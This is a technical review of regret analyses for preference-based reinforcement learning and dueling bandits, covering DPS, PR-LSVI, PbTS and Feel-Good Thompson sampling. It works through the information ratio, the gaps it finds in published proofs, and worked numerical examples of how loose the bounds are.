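Bayesian linear regression is also used in linear bandits, where each action has a feature vector x and returns a noisy number with mean r·x. Standard proofs bound the regret of an action by the learner's uncertainty about it and add up the terms xᵀM⁻¹x over all rounds. Playing x adds xxᵀ to M, which shrinks the uncertainty about x itself, so the sum grows only logarithmically.

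In DPS, each of the two trajectories incurs regret, but M grows only by their difference. In the task with one state, two actions and H = 2, M was [[5, −4], [−4, 5]] after one answer. If action 2 is the better one and both policies take it twice in every later episode, each trajectory has the count vector (0, 2), so its term in the sum is 20/9, or about 2.2. The difference between the trajectories is zero, so M never changes. Over 1,000 episodes, the sum for one policy reaches about 2,200, even though the regret is zero. If the learner instead started with M equal to the identity matrix and observed each trajectory's total reward, the same sum would be about 11.

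Novoseller and colleagues show that this problem arises in any deterministic environment. As the learner improves, its two trajectories coincide more often, and the quantity that the standard proof must bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They compare regret directly with the information gained instead. Their proof follows the three-step outline of the Self-Sparring proof. It first shows that the policies converge to the optimum, then bounds one policy's regret against an opponent drawn from a fixed distribution, and finally lets that distribution drift towards a limit. The same bound applies to each of the two policies, and adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

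### Convergence to the optimal policy

The sampled dynamics converge to the true dynamics if the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair it can reach. To see that it does, suppose it stopped visiting one of them. It would get no more evidence about that pair's reward, so the reward distribution there would stay wide while the estimates stayed bounded. In every later episode, the learner would then have at least some fixed chance of sampling a reward so high that the best policy for that sample would lead to the pair. The learner would eventually visit the pair again, which contradicts the supposition.

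For the rewards, the proof must show that the Gaussian narrows in every direction that affects the choice of policy. Suppose it stayed wide in one such direction. The two independent draws would then regularly land far out on opposite sides, so the resulting policies would be optimized for opposite goals, and their trajectories would differ in a way that gives information about that direction. M would therefore grow there in proportion to the number of episodes, while β² grows only logarithmically, so the covariance β²M⁻¹ would shrink, contradicting the assumption that the Gaussian stayed wide.

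There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap in value between the optimal policy and any worse one. Once the draws are accurate enough to put every policy's value within half that gap of the truth, the policy that is best for the draw is also truly optimal. (If several policies tie for best, this argument shows only that worse ones die out.)

Part of this step is false if read literally. The paper's Proposition 2 states that the drawn rewards converge to their true values, but their overall level does not. The appendix deals with this by calling a direction irrelevant if changing the rewards along it alters every policy's value by the same amount. Novoseller and colleagues give the overall level as an example and project the draws onto the remaining directions. The part of the reward vector that affects the choice of policy therefore converges, which is enough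 for the rest of the proof.

### Regret per unit of information

The second step uses the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in their 2016 analysis of Thompson sampling. For one of the two policies in a given episode, it is

Γ = (expected regret)² / (expected information about which policy is optimal).

Information here means a reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log n when n possibilities are equally likely. When Γ is small, the learner has large regret only in episodes that also give it a lot of information.

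Suppose that in the one-state task, one action yields a trajectory worth 0.25 more than the other, and the learner considers each action equally likely to be the better one. The opponent always takes action 1. The policy under study takes each action with probability 1/2, so it picks the worse one half the time and its expected regret is 0.125. If it takes action 1, the trajectories are identical and the answer is worthless. If it takes action 2, the person picks the better trajectory with probability 3/4, and her answer reduces the entropy by 0.131 on average. The expected information is half of that, 0.065, so

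Γ = 0.125² / 0.065 ≈ 0.24.

A cap on Γ limits total regret because there is only so much to learn. In each episode, expected regret is √(Γ × information). If Γ never exceeds C, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the total over K episodes by

√(C × K × total information).

Total information cannot exceed the entropy of the optimal policy under the prior. There are at most A^(SH) deterministic policies, so this entropy is at most SH log A. With C = SA/2, the regret of one policy is therefore at most

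√(SA/2 · K · SH log A) = S √(AKH log A / 2),

and doubling this gives the rate in the theorem.

It remains to show that Γ is at most SA/2. With the dynamics known, the proof builds a large matrix with one row and one column for each policy. The entry in row j and column k records how much the expected label from running policy j would change if the learner found out that policy k was optimal. The proof weights each entry by the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities of being optimal. Three facts about this matrix give the cap:

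- Its diagonal entries add up to the expected regret. This requires the learner to run each policy with exactly the probability that the policy is optimal given the data.
- Twice the sum of its squared entries is at most the expected information.
- For any square matrix, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries.

Together, these show that Γ is at most half the rank. In RiverSwim, the matrix has 2^300 rows, but its rank is at most SA = 12 because each entry is the inner product of two vectors of length SA: the change in expected rewards on learning that k is optimal, and the expected difference in visit counts between policy j and its opponent. Since the count differences sum to zero, the rank is at most SA − 1. The unknown reward level therefore does not weaken this part of the proof, and it slightly lowers the bound.

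### Where the linear link comes in

Regret is a loss of utility, but the learner observes only labels. Let x₁ be the opponent's count vector, x₂ that of the policy under study, and x* the one that the optimal policy would have produced. Under the linear link, the gap in expected labels between running the optimal policy and running the policy under study is

r·(x* − x₁) − r·(x₂ − x₁) = r·(x* − x₂).

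The opponent's utility cancels, leaving exactly the utility lost. The bound on the rank also depends on the linear link, because the link makes each entry a product of two vectors.

Under a logistic link, the opponent's utility does not cancel. For the delivery robot, short-then-clear is worth 0.4 more than long-then-clear. The next table gives the resulting gap in expected labels against each possible opponent. In the last column, all utilities are ten times as large, which represents a person who chooses much more consistently.

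| Opponent's trajectory | Linear | Logistic | Logistic, utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clear | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.482 |
| Long, clear | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.482 |
| Short, mud | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.002 |

In the last column, the same loss of utility changes the expected label about 200 times less when the opponent ends up in mud, because the person almost always prefers either alternative to the mud.

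In a deterministic environment, multiplying the regret bound by κ could repair this, since the utility lost is at most κ times the gap in expected labels. With random dynamics, the gap in expected labels can even have the wrong sign. If the utilities are still ten times as large and the short route reaches the clear path with probability 0.55, the long route is optimal, with an expected utility of 12 against 11.5, but it wins only 46% of comparisons with the short route. Switching from the short route to the long one raises expected utility by 0.5 but lowers the expected label by 0.04, whichever route the opponent takes, so a proof that measures regret by labels would count this improvement as a loss.

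The convergence step does not depend on the linear link in the same way, and Novoseller's thesis extends it to the logistic link. Novoseller and colleagues conjecture that their method for bounding regret could also extend to the logistic link, citing later analyses of the information ratio in logistic bandits.

### Dividing zero by zero

When the dynamics are unknown, the rank bound no longer holds exactly. Learning that a policy is optimal then changes the learner's beliefs about the dynamics as well as the rewards, so the two vectors can't be fully separated. The appendix splits the matrix into a part with rank at most SA and a remainder that vanishes as the beliefs about the dynamics converge. It derives from this that the limit of Γ is at most SA/2.

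That conclusion does not follow from the argument. Total information is at most SH log A however long the algorithm runs, so the expected information per episode must fall to zero, and so must the main part of the matrix. Γ then becomes a ratio of two quantities that both go to zero, and it can exceed the cap if the remainder shrinks more slowly than the main part. The proof would have to show that the remainder shrinks faster. Novoseller and colleagues expect the algorithm to learn the dynamics much sooner than the rewards, which makes the missing step plausible, but they do not prove it.

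The third step has the same weakness. It relies on the claim that as the opponent's distribution converges, the information per episode converges to its value under the limiting distribution. That value is also zero in the limit, so the argument does not control the ratio.

With known dynamics, however, the third step is unnecessary. DPS draws the opponent's policy using only the history, so given the history, the draw is independent of the true rewards and of the other policy. The calculation for a fixed opponent needs only this independence, so it applies to the actual opponent in every episode, and the convergence step is unnecessary as well. If the draws come from the exact posterior, the Bayesian regret is at most S√(2AKH log A) for every K, with no limit and no δ.

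*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) uses the same independence in a one-step setting. It adds an exploration term designed for duels, which avoids a cross term between the two arms. The resulting regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, for d features and T rounds, which is close to the minimax rate.

### Draws that do not come from the posterior

The proof also assumes that the learner draws from the true posterior, a condition the theorem does not list. The appendix uses this assumption to show that DPS runs each policy with exactly the probability that the policy is optimal, which the upper bound on Γ requires. But the convergence step uses the Gaussian widened by β, which is not the posterior for binary labels. The two parts of the appendix therefore analyse different algorithms, and the appendix does not address the mismatch.

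Novoseller's thesis acknowledges that the Gaussian is inexact but says that posterior sampling can still achieve low regret if the distribution stays close enough to the truth and spreads widely enough around it. The thesis takes this principle from proofs for linear bandits, and those proofs fail when the learner sees only differences, so the principle cannot fill the gap in the argument about Γ.

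The theorem also bounds Bayesian regret "with probability 1 − δ", which can't be taken literally because Bayesian regret is an average, and so a single number. The δ comes from the convergence step, where it is the chance that the true rewards fall outside the learner's confidence region at some point. The theorem makes sense if it covers only the cases where the rewards stay inside that region. A bound on the full average would also have to include the regret from the other cases, which could be as large as δ times the maximum possible regret and so could grow linearly with K. A common remedy is to set δ to about 1/K, but that would need a new proof here because the theorem gives a limit for a fixed δ.

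The thesis describes its regret analysis for the linear link as "based on empirically bounding the information ratio", which means estimating Γ in simulations. With known dynamics, Novoseller ran 600 simulations in which the learner received noisy numerical differences in utility, and another 80 with binary preferences. The binary runs lasted 1,000 episodes each and used Markov chain Monte Carlo to approximate draws from the exact posterior. In every run, the largest estimated ratio was well below SA. These results support the argument for known dynamics, where it already holds, but do not test it while the learner is still learning the dynamics. The environments were also tiny, for example with three states, two actions and four steps.

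Even a correct asymptotic theorem would not show how many comparisons a designer needs. Novoseller and colleagues named finite-time guarantees as a goal for future work. Xu, Wang and colleagues present *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) as the first finite-time analysis of the general preference-based problem. Their algorithms find a near-optimal policy with high probability, but this guarantee concerns the final policy and does not bound cumulative regret.

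### How large the bound is

Suppose the rate did hold as a finite bound. In RiverSwim, with S = 6, A = 2 and H = 50, it comes to

6 · √(2 · 2 · 50 · K · log 2) ≈ 70.6 √K.

Under the linear link, the utilities of two trajectories can differ by at most 1/2, because a larger difference would make the probability of preferring one of them exceed 1. Each of the two policies therefore loses at most 1/2 per episode, so their combined regret after K episodes is at most K.

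| Episodes | Bound on regret | Largest possible regret | Bound as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,234 | 1,000 | 223% |
| 5,000 | 4,995 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 9,991 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 49,953 | 500,000 | 10% |

The bound doesn't rule out the maximum possible regret until the person has answered about 5,000 questions, and it guarantees at most a tenth of that maximum only after half a million. The exoskeleton users in Novoseller's thesis tried only 20 or 30 gaits each. The asymptotic theorem is weaker still, because it allows an initial period of unspecified length in which regret can be at its maximum.

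Much of this looseness comes from the entropy term. The entropy equals SH log A only if all 2^300 policies in RiverSwim are equally likely to be optimal, including those that switch direction at arbitrary steps. If the prior allowed only the 64 policies that always take the same action in the same state, the entropy would be at most 6 log 2, which is 50 times smaller. The bound would then fall to about 10√K and become informative after 100 episodes.

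## Worst-case guarantees from randomized linear models

A complete proof for DPS would still bound only Bayesian regret, which can be low even if the learner fails badly in one environment. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with numerical rewards. A learner chooses between two actions in each round, and its prior gives equal weight to N models. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 in every model. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 in one model and at most 0.4 in the others.

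Thompson sampling tries action 2 only when it draws the one favourable model, which has probability 1/N. After any other draw it takes action 1, and the posterior stays the same because all the models agree about that action. If the favourable model is the true one, regret over T rounds is at least 0.5 · T · (1 − 1/N)^T, which grows in proportion to T until T gets close to N.

Suppose N is a million and T is 10,000. In the bad environment, the learner has about a 1% chance of ever trying action 2, and its expected regret is about 4,975 out of a possible 5,000. Yet its Bayesian regret is only about 0.008, assuming one try of action 2 identifies the true model, because the prior gives the bad environment a weight of one in a million and action 1 is better in all the others. Learning from comparisons does not help, because two independent draws almost always both pick action 1, and comparing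 action 1 with itself gives no information.

### Why optimistic methods are hard to compute

Optimistic algorithms for trajectory preferences already had worst-case bounds. *Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2021) proved one, and *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) proved another for general classes of models. The latter also gives a lower bound indicating that its method is near-optimal for linear models. But Wu and Sun point out that nobody knows how to run these algorithms efficiently, even in small tabular MDPs.

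One obstacle is that uncertainty about a trajectory does not split into separate amounts for each step. In the delivery robot example, the person's first answer was that they preferred long-then-clear to short-then-mud. After that answer, the learner's variance for the difference in utility between two trajectories is xᵀM⁻¹x, where x is the difference between their count vectors. With λ = 1, this variance is 1.2 if the trajectories differ only in their route or only in their ending. It is 0.8 for long-then-clear against short-then-mud, which differ in both, because the person has already compared those two.

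An optimistic planner adds a bonus for uncertainty, but with trajectory-level data the bonus at one step can depend on earlier steps. Value iteration cannot use such a bonus because it picks an action at each state without regard to how the learner got there. Optimistic methods therefore search a set of models that fit the data, which according to Wu and Sun takes computation at least exponential in H.

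The other obstacle is that the learner has to choose two policies. *Dueling RL* bounds each episode's regret partly by the learner's uncertainty about the difference between the two policies' expected features. Its algorithm looks for the pair with the largest such uncertainty among all policies that could still be optimal. Ordinary planning methods optimise one policy at a time, and listing every policy that could still be optimal is infeasible when RiverSwim alone has 2^300 policies.

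### PR-LSVI, step by step

Wu and Sun's algorithm, Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI), replaces the search with a random draw of rewards like the one in DPS. The spread of the draws reflects uncertainty about whole trajectories, but each draw assigns one reward to each state-action pair, so the algorithm can plan with value iteration. According to Wu and Sun, PR-LSVI is the first preference-based algorithm to combine sublinear worst-case regret with polynomial running time, even for tabular MDPs.

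The algorithm assumes a linear MDP. The designer supplies a vector φ(s, a) of d features for each state-action pair. The reward is φ(s, a)·θ for an unknown vector θ, and the probability of moving to state s′ is φ(s, a)·μ(s′) for an unknown vector μ(s′). Every tabular MDP is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, which makes d equal to SA. The assumption is strong in larger problems because the same d features must represent both the rewards and the dynamics exactly.

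The designer must also know an upper bound B on the Euclidean norm of θ, and the sum of the features over a trajectory must have norm at most 1. In a tabular MDP, this sum is the count vector, whose norm can reach H, so the designer divides the features by H and multiplies B by H.

An episode goes as follows:

1. Find the reward vector of length at most B that makes the person's past answers most likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is a concave problem, which standard methods solve efficiently.
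2. Add Gaussian noise with covariance σ²M⁻¹ to this estimate. M is the matrix from DPS, with x now the difference between two trajectories' features.
3. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, use linear regression to predict the value of the next state from the current features, and add Gaussian noise to the coefficients. The noise is largest for features that the learner has rarely seen at that step.
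4. If a state-action pair has too little data for a sensible prediction, replace the prediction with H − h, the most that the learner could still earn after step h.
5. Run the policy that takes the best action according to these noisy values, and also run the policy from the previous episode.
6. Ask the person to compare the two trajectories, but only if the learner is unsure enough about the answer.

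Step 4 is needed because noise in a rarely visited direction can make the predicted values far too high. The algorithm blends the prediction with H − h over an intermediate range, so the values never jump. Clipping all values to the feasible range would bias the noise, and the proof would not go through.

PR-LSVI resembles DPS but is not strictly posterior sampling, because it has no prior and never draws a set of transition probabilities. The required noise width comes from the proof, much as β in DPS came from the theory of linear bandits. The regression in step 3 also discards some evidence, since it uses only the new policy's transitions even though the second run is just as informative about the dynamics.

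### Why the opponent is the previous policy

Comparisons cannot show how good the new policy π is in absolute terms, so the proof tracks its estimated advantage over the previous policy π′. This advantage is the value of π in the noisy model minus the value of π′ under the same noisy rewards and the true dynamics.

The proof requires this estimate to be optimistic with some fixed probability, meaning at least as large as the true advantage of the optimal policy over π′. Since π is the best policy in the noisy model, its estimated advantage over π′ is at least as large as the optimal policy's estimated advantage. The estimate is therefore optimistic whenever the noisy model does not underestimate the optimal policy's advantage over π′.

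Let x be the difference between the expected features of the optimal policy and those of π′. Wu and Sun set σ so that, with high probability, the error in the fitted reward changes the optimal policy's advantage over π′ by at most σ√(xᵀM⁻¹x). The noise changes this advantage by a Gaussian amount whose standard deviation equals that bound. The noise therefore outweighs any error within the bound when it is more than one standard deviation above zero, which happens in about 16% of draws. The noise in step 3 offsets errors about the dynamics in the same way.

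This argument requires x to be fixed before the learner draws the noise, which holds because the learner chose π′ in the previous episode. If both policies came from the same draw, they would be identical, and the estimated advantage would be zero however bad the policy was.

The usual linear-bandit proof fails for DPS because comparisons might never reduce the uncertainty about single trajectories. Comparing π with the previous policy π′ also avoids this problem, because the regret of π then depends on the uncertainty about the difference between the two policies, which comparing their trajectories reduces. If π and π′ coincide, the person's answer adds no information, but the estimated advantage is also zero. This can keep happening only if π′ is already close to optimal, because otherwise about one draw in six would make another policy look better than π′, leaving aside errors about the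 dynamics.

Apart from the first and last episodes, the opponents are the same sequence of policies shifted by one, so the total regret is twice the regret of the new policies. A fixed opponent would also be independent of the noise, but unless it were optimal, it would add the same regret in every episode, and total regret would grow linearly. A second independent draw, as in DPS, would also be independent of the noise but would require planning twice. Wu and Sun also recommend their choice of opponent in practice. Some applied work instead compares two trajectories from a single policy, which become more alike as the policy becomes more deterministic.

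### When to ask

Human answers are expensive, so PR-LSVI asks for one only when plausible reward vectors disagree about the comparison. It considers two independent draws from the reward distribution in step 2 and calculates how much they differ, on average, about the gap in utility between the two trajectories. If this average is above a threshold ε, it asks. The learner can estimate the average by drawing many reward vectors, which is much easier than searching a set of plausible models. Because the draws are Gaussian, the average equals

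(2σ/√π) · √(xᵀM⁻¹x),

where x is now the difference between the features of the two actual trajectories and π is the number 3.14. The rule therefore asks exactly when the learner's uncertainty about the difference is large.

Wu and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret over K episodes is at most of order

εK√d + √K · d³H^(5/2)γ + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

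and the number of questions is at most of order

d⁴γ⁴/ε², where γ = √(κ + B²).

The first term is the regret from questions that the learner skips, and the second is the regret from learning. The third does not grow with K and covers the early episodes in which truncation is active.

The bound on questions looks looser than necessary. Each question adds xxᵀ to M, and the standard argument for linear bandits shows that the sum of xᵀM⁻¹x over the questions is at most order d. Under the rule, every question has xᵀM⁻¹x above πε²/(4σ²), so there are at most order dσ²/ε² questions. Since σ is of order γ√d, this is order d²γ²/ε², which is smaller than the stated bound by a factor of d²γ².

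The threshold ε sets the balance between regret and the number of questions. Wu and Sun write ε = K^(−β), where β is an exponent between 0 and 1/2, unrelated to the widening factor in DPS. In terms of K alone, regret is then of order K^(1−β) and the number of questions is of order K^(2β). For a million episodes, this gives the following.

| β | Threshold ε | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
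| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With β = 1/4, the person answers about one question per thousand episodes, and the average regret per episode is about 0.03. The designer has to choose ε in advance, so needs to know roughly how many episodes there will be.

No algorithm can improve on these exponents. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order √K in some environment. It also proves that any algorithm whose regret is at most of order K^(1−β) must ask at least order K^(2β) questions in some environment. These results are for contextual dueling bandits, in which the learner sees information about the situation (the context) before choosing two actions. Such bandits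 are single-step MDPs, so the lower bounds also apply to MDPs.

An example with two options whose values differ by a small gap Δ shows why. A learner needs about 1/Δ² comparisons to tell them apart, and it loses about Δ per episode if it cannot. Over K = 1,000,000 episodes with Δ = 0.032, the learner must either use about 1,000 comparisons or incur a regret of about 32,000, as in the second row of the table.

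Sekhari and colleagues also designed AURORA, an algorithm that queries a preference only if more than one action could still be the best in the current context. When the best action always leads by a clear margin, AURORA's regret and number of queries both grow only logarithmically. However, AURORA does not have to explore unknown dynamics.

### How much the bound guarantees

The exponents are optimal, but the other factors are very large. For the delivery robot, d = 4, H = 2 and κ is about 9.5. Every trajectory has features of length √2, so dividing them by √2 gives them unit length. With rewards between 0 and 1, B² is then 8 and γ is about 4.2. If all constants and logarithms are set to 1, the second term of the regret bound is about 1,500√K and the third is about 430 million. The two policies together can lose at most 4 per episode, so the bound is no better than this trivial limit until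 the robot has made roughly 110 million pairs of deliveries.

The bound on the number of questions is no better. With a million episodes and β = 1/4, the stated factor d⁴γ⁴ raises the table's 1,000 questions to about 79 million, more than the number of episodes. The tighter count gives about 280,000. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H can be loose. Their contribution is theoretical, and they do not test PR-LSVI in simulation.

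### Thompson sampling with added optimism

PR-LSVI's worst-case guarantee depends on the linear model as well as the noise. In a linear model where each action has its own coefficient, Gaussian noise always gives an untried action a fair chance of looking best. But in Zhang's example, only one model in a million favours action 2, and Zhang notes that randomized least squares doesn't explore enough there either.

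Zhang's remedy, Feel-Good Thompson sampling, shifts posterior weight towards optimistic models. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every model by e^(λm), where m is the highest reward the model predicts for that round (up to a cap) and λ is a small number that the designer chooses. In the example, the favourable model predicts 1 and all the others predict 0.5. With T = 10,000 and λ = 1/√T = 0.01, the favourable model's weight grows by about 0.5% relative to the others in every round, even though the learner observes nothing new. After about 2,800 rounds it would hold half the total weight, and the learner will usually have drawn it well before then. Expected regret falls from about 4,975 to about 800. In the environments where action 2 is worse, the added optimism leads to a single bad try, again assuming that one try is enough to show whether action 2 is worse.

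Li, Zhao and Gu adapted this idea to contextual dueling bandits in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, assumes that rewards are linear in d features and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, it draws two reward vectors independently and picks the best action under each.

The optimism term needed a change. A model that adds the same constant to every reward promises more but predicts the same answers, so the comparisons could never correct it. FGTS.CDB therefore rewards a model for the advantage it promises over the opponent's action:

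highest reward under the model − reward of the opponent's action under the model.

Any added constant cancels. PR-LSVI uses the same kind of quantity when it measures the new policy's advantage over the previous one.

The proof relies on the independence of the two draws. It splits the regret of each action into the drawn model's error about the difference between the two actions and any shortfall in optimism, meaning the amount by which the model underestimates the best action's true advantage over the opponent. The shortfall depends on the drawn model and the opponent's action, but not on the learner's action. Given the history, the opponent's action is independent of the drawn model, so the proof can replace the drawn model with an average over the posterior, which the optimism term controls directly. This step would fail if the learner had picked the second action in response to the first.

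This argument gives the d√T bound on regret over T rounds mentioned earlier. Li, Zhao and Gu also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least this order in some environment.

In their simulations, with 32 actions, up to 15 features and 2,500 rounds, FGTS.CDB had much lower regret than three optimistic algorithms, even though they tuned the main setting of each competing algorithm. FGTS.CDB also did well without the optimism term, which surprised them. Plain Thompson sampling may therefore be good enough in ordinary linear problems. However, the simulations used randomly generated features and contained nothing like the hidden action in Zhang's example.

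### The price of nearly certain answers

The bound d√T also omits a factor that depends on κ, the reciprocal of the link function's smallest slope. In PR-LSVI this factor enters through γ = √(κ + B²). The next table leaves out B and uses the Bradley-Terry link with rewards between 0 and 1.

| H | κ | Leading regret term, √κ | Fixed regret term, κ^(3/2) | Questions, κ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 29 | 91 |
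| 10 | 22,000 | 148 | 3.3 million | 490 million |
| 20 | 490 million | 22,000 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^17 |

Because the bound grows like √K, an extra factor of 148 means the learner needs about 22,000 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret.

The square root arises because answers are less noisy where the curve is flatter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of an answer is Φ(x) · (1 − Φ(x)), which is also the slope of the curve, so answers have almost no noise where the curve is flat. After n answers to the same comparison, the estimated probability is off by about √(slope/n). Dividing by the slope turns this into an error in utility of about √(κ/n) at the flattest point. If one trajectory is worth 10 more than another, the person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. The learner therefore needs about 22,000 answers to estimate the gap to within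 1, which is about as many as it takes to see the person pick the worse trajectory once.

Wu and Sun's proof contains a slip where it converts its bound on squared errors in the preference probabilities into one on squared errors in utility. With a slope of at least 1/κ, a squared error in probability is at least 1/κ² times the squared error in utility, but the proof uses 1/κ. Correcting this step alone would put κ rather than √κ in the leading term. For the Bradley-Terry link, one can recover the stated rate with the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that accounts for the low noise in nearly certain answers. For links in general, the argument supports only κ, though this matters less for the linear link, where κ is just 2H.

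The full statement of FGTS.CDB's theorem includes a similar factor, e^B, where rewards lie between −B and B. Two rewards can then differ by up to 2B, so e^B is almost exactly √κ. At B = 5, it is again 148.

Two papers from September 2026 remove this factor from the leading term for bandits. Both rely on the fact that a lopsided comparison requires at least one bad action. If both actions are nearly optimal, their rewards are nearly equal, so the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is close to its maximum of 1/4. As the learner improves, its comparisons become more informative relative to the size of the gap between the actions. The flat part of the curve matters only in rounds with high regret, and the proofs bound how much regret those rounds can add.

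*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called GINOP. It chooses both actions together to maximise the sum of their estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between those rewards. The bonus is zero if the two actions are the same, which discourages uninformative comparisons.

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SI-CDB, which first picks the action with the highest estimated reward and then an optimistic opponent. The analysis gives a reason to count the regret of both actions even when only the first one matters. If the opponent is poor, the comparison can be lopsided and give the learner little information, however good the first action is. Zhang and colleagues credit Di and colleagues with an earlier,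 similar method for linear rewards, and both new papers extend the approach to general classes of reward functions.

For linear rewards with d = 10 and B = 5, the three bounds compare as follows, again with constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Algorithm | General form | Growing term | Fixed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGTS.CDB | e^B · d√T | 1,480√T | None |
| GINOP | d√T + κd³ | 10√T | 22 million |
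| SI-CDB | d√(BT) + κ²d²B² | 22√T | 1.2 trillion |

κ has moved into a fixed cost, and that cost is large. GINOP's bound becomes smaller than that of FGTS.CDB only after about 220 million rounds. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct rewards, which holds for the growing term but not for the early rounds. GINOP did beat FGTS.CDB in their simulations, which also had 10 features but lasted only 2,000 rounds. The bounds cannot explain an advantage that appears so early.

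GINOP and SI-CDB use optimism rather than posterior sampling. Both keep a set of plausible reward functions, which can take a lot of computation to search when the function class is general. Neither covers unknown dynamics, and their central argument does not apply directly to trajectories. In a bandit, two near-optimal actions must have nearly equal rewards, but two runs of an optimal policy can have very different utilities. Suppose the delivery robot's utilities are ten times as large and the short route reaches the clear path with probability 0.9. The short route is then optimal. When both policies take it, one run ends in mud and the other on the clear path in 18% of episodes. Those two trajectories differ in utility by 10, where the slope of the link function is about 1/22,000, even though neither policy has any regret.

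## Thompson sampling with general reward and dynamics models

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) calls the linear model behind PR-LSVI restrictive, citing a result by Lee and Oh that the number of features may have to grow with the number of states. Wu and Sun's second algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), needs no features. The designer can use any class of reward functions and any class of dynamics, including neural networks, as long as there is a prior over each, but the guarantee covers only Bayesian regret.

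### One draw, two posteriors

Each episode of PbTS goes as follows:

1. Compute a posterior over the dynamics from the observed transitions and a separate posterior over rewards from the person's answers.
2. Draw one set of dynamics and one reward function.
3. Find the optimal policy for this pair with an ordinary planner, such as value iteration.
4. Run this policy, and run the previous episode's policy as its opponent.
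5. Ask for a comparison if independent draws from the reward posterior disagree enough about the two trajectories, as in PR-LSVI.

Unlike DPS and PR-LSVI, PbTS uses the exact posteriors. If the person prefers short-then-clear to long-then-clear, PbTS multiplies the weight of each candidate reward function by the probability of that answer under the candidate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this probability is 0.60 for a candidate that assigns the short route a reward 0.4 higher than the long one, and 0.40 for a candidate that assigns it a reward 0.4 lower.

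Separate posteriors over rewards and dynamics carry the same information as a joint posterior if the prior treats the two as independent. Transitions depend only on the dynamics, and preferences between given trajectories depend only on the rewards, so rewards and dynamics remain independent after every update.

### Splitting the regret

Write r and P for the true rewards and dynamics, r′ and P′ for the drawn ones, π for the new policy and π₀ for its opponent. V(π; r, P) is the value of π under r and P. By the posterior-sampling identity, the expected loss of π is the expectation of

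V(π; r′, P′) − V(π; r, P).

Trajectory preferences cannot make r′ accurate at every state-action pair, so Wu and Sun use the opponent policy π₀ instead of comparing r′ with r at each pair the learner visits, as a proof with numerical rewards would. The history determines π₀, and given the history, r′ has the same distribution as r. V(π₀; r, P) and V(π₀; r′, P) therefore have the same expectation, so adding the first and subtracting the second leaves the expected loss unchanged. Adding and subtracting V(π; r′, P) as well splits the loss into two terms.

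Dynamics term: V(π; r′, P′) − V(π; r′, P)

Reward term: [V(π; r′, P) − V(π₀; r′, P)] − [V(π; r, P) − V(π₀; r, P)]

The dynamics term is the error from planning with the wrong transition probabilities. It is at most H times the summed distance between the drawn and true next-state probabilities along the run. If the robot draws p = 0.9 when the true value is 0.3, this distance is 0.6 on the short route, so the error is at most 2 · 0.6 = 1.2. The actual error is 0.6 if finishing on the clear path is worth 1 more than finishing in mud.

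The reward term measures the error in the advantage of π over π₀ computed under r′. It depends only on differences in utility between the two trajectories, which the person's answers give information about.

Replacing r with r′ in the opponent's value requires rewards and dynamics to be independent. Suppose instead that the prior gives equal weight to two worlds, one where p = 0.9 and the clear path is worth 1, and one where p = 0.3 and the clear path is worth 0. The clear path then adds (0.9 · 1 + 0.3 · 0)/2 = 0.45 to the short route's value on average. But r′ is drawn independently of the true p, so pairing it with the true dynamics gives only 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30. A designer with such a prior could draw rewards and dynamics jointly and replace V(π₀; r, P) with V(π₀; r′, P′), but this adds a second dynamics error, for the opponent's run.

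The algorithm as written also conflicts with its proof. Its formula for the dynamics posterior uses only the new policy's transitions, while the proof conditions on both runs. In the earlier example where the robot gives p = 0.9 and p = 0.3 equal weight, suppose the new policy first takes the long route while the opponent takes the short one and lands in mud. The probability that p = 0.9 should then fall to 1/8, but the formula leaves it at 1/2. As a result, the next new policy has an expected loss of 0.15 instead of 0.066. Updating on both runs fixes the problem and has no drawback.

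### Measuring how hard a class is to learn

The proof must still show that the drawn models soon become accurate wherever the learner goes next. For rewards, it uses the set of candidate reward functions whose predictions on past comparisons are close to those of the best-fitting candidate. This set very likely contains the true reward function. It is just as likely to contain r′, which has the same distribution as the true reward function given the history. PbTS never has to compute the set, since only the proof uses it.

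The bracketing number determines how large this set must be. A bracket of width ω is a pair of functions, one above the other and at most ω apart, and it covers every function between them. The bracketing number is the smallest number of these brackets that covers the whole class. If a class needs more brackets, more candidates could fit the data by chance, so the set must be larger, but its size depends on the bracketing number only through its logarithm.

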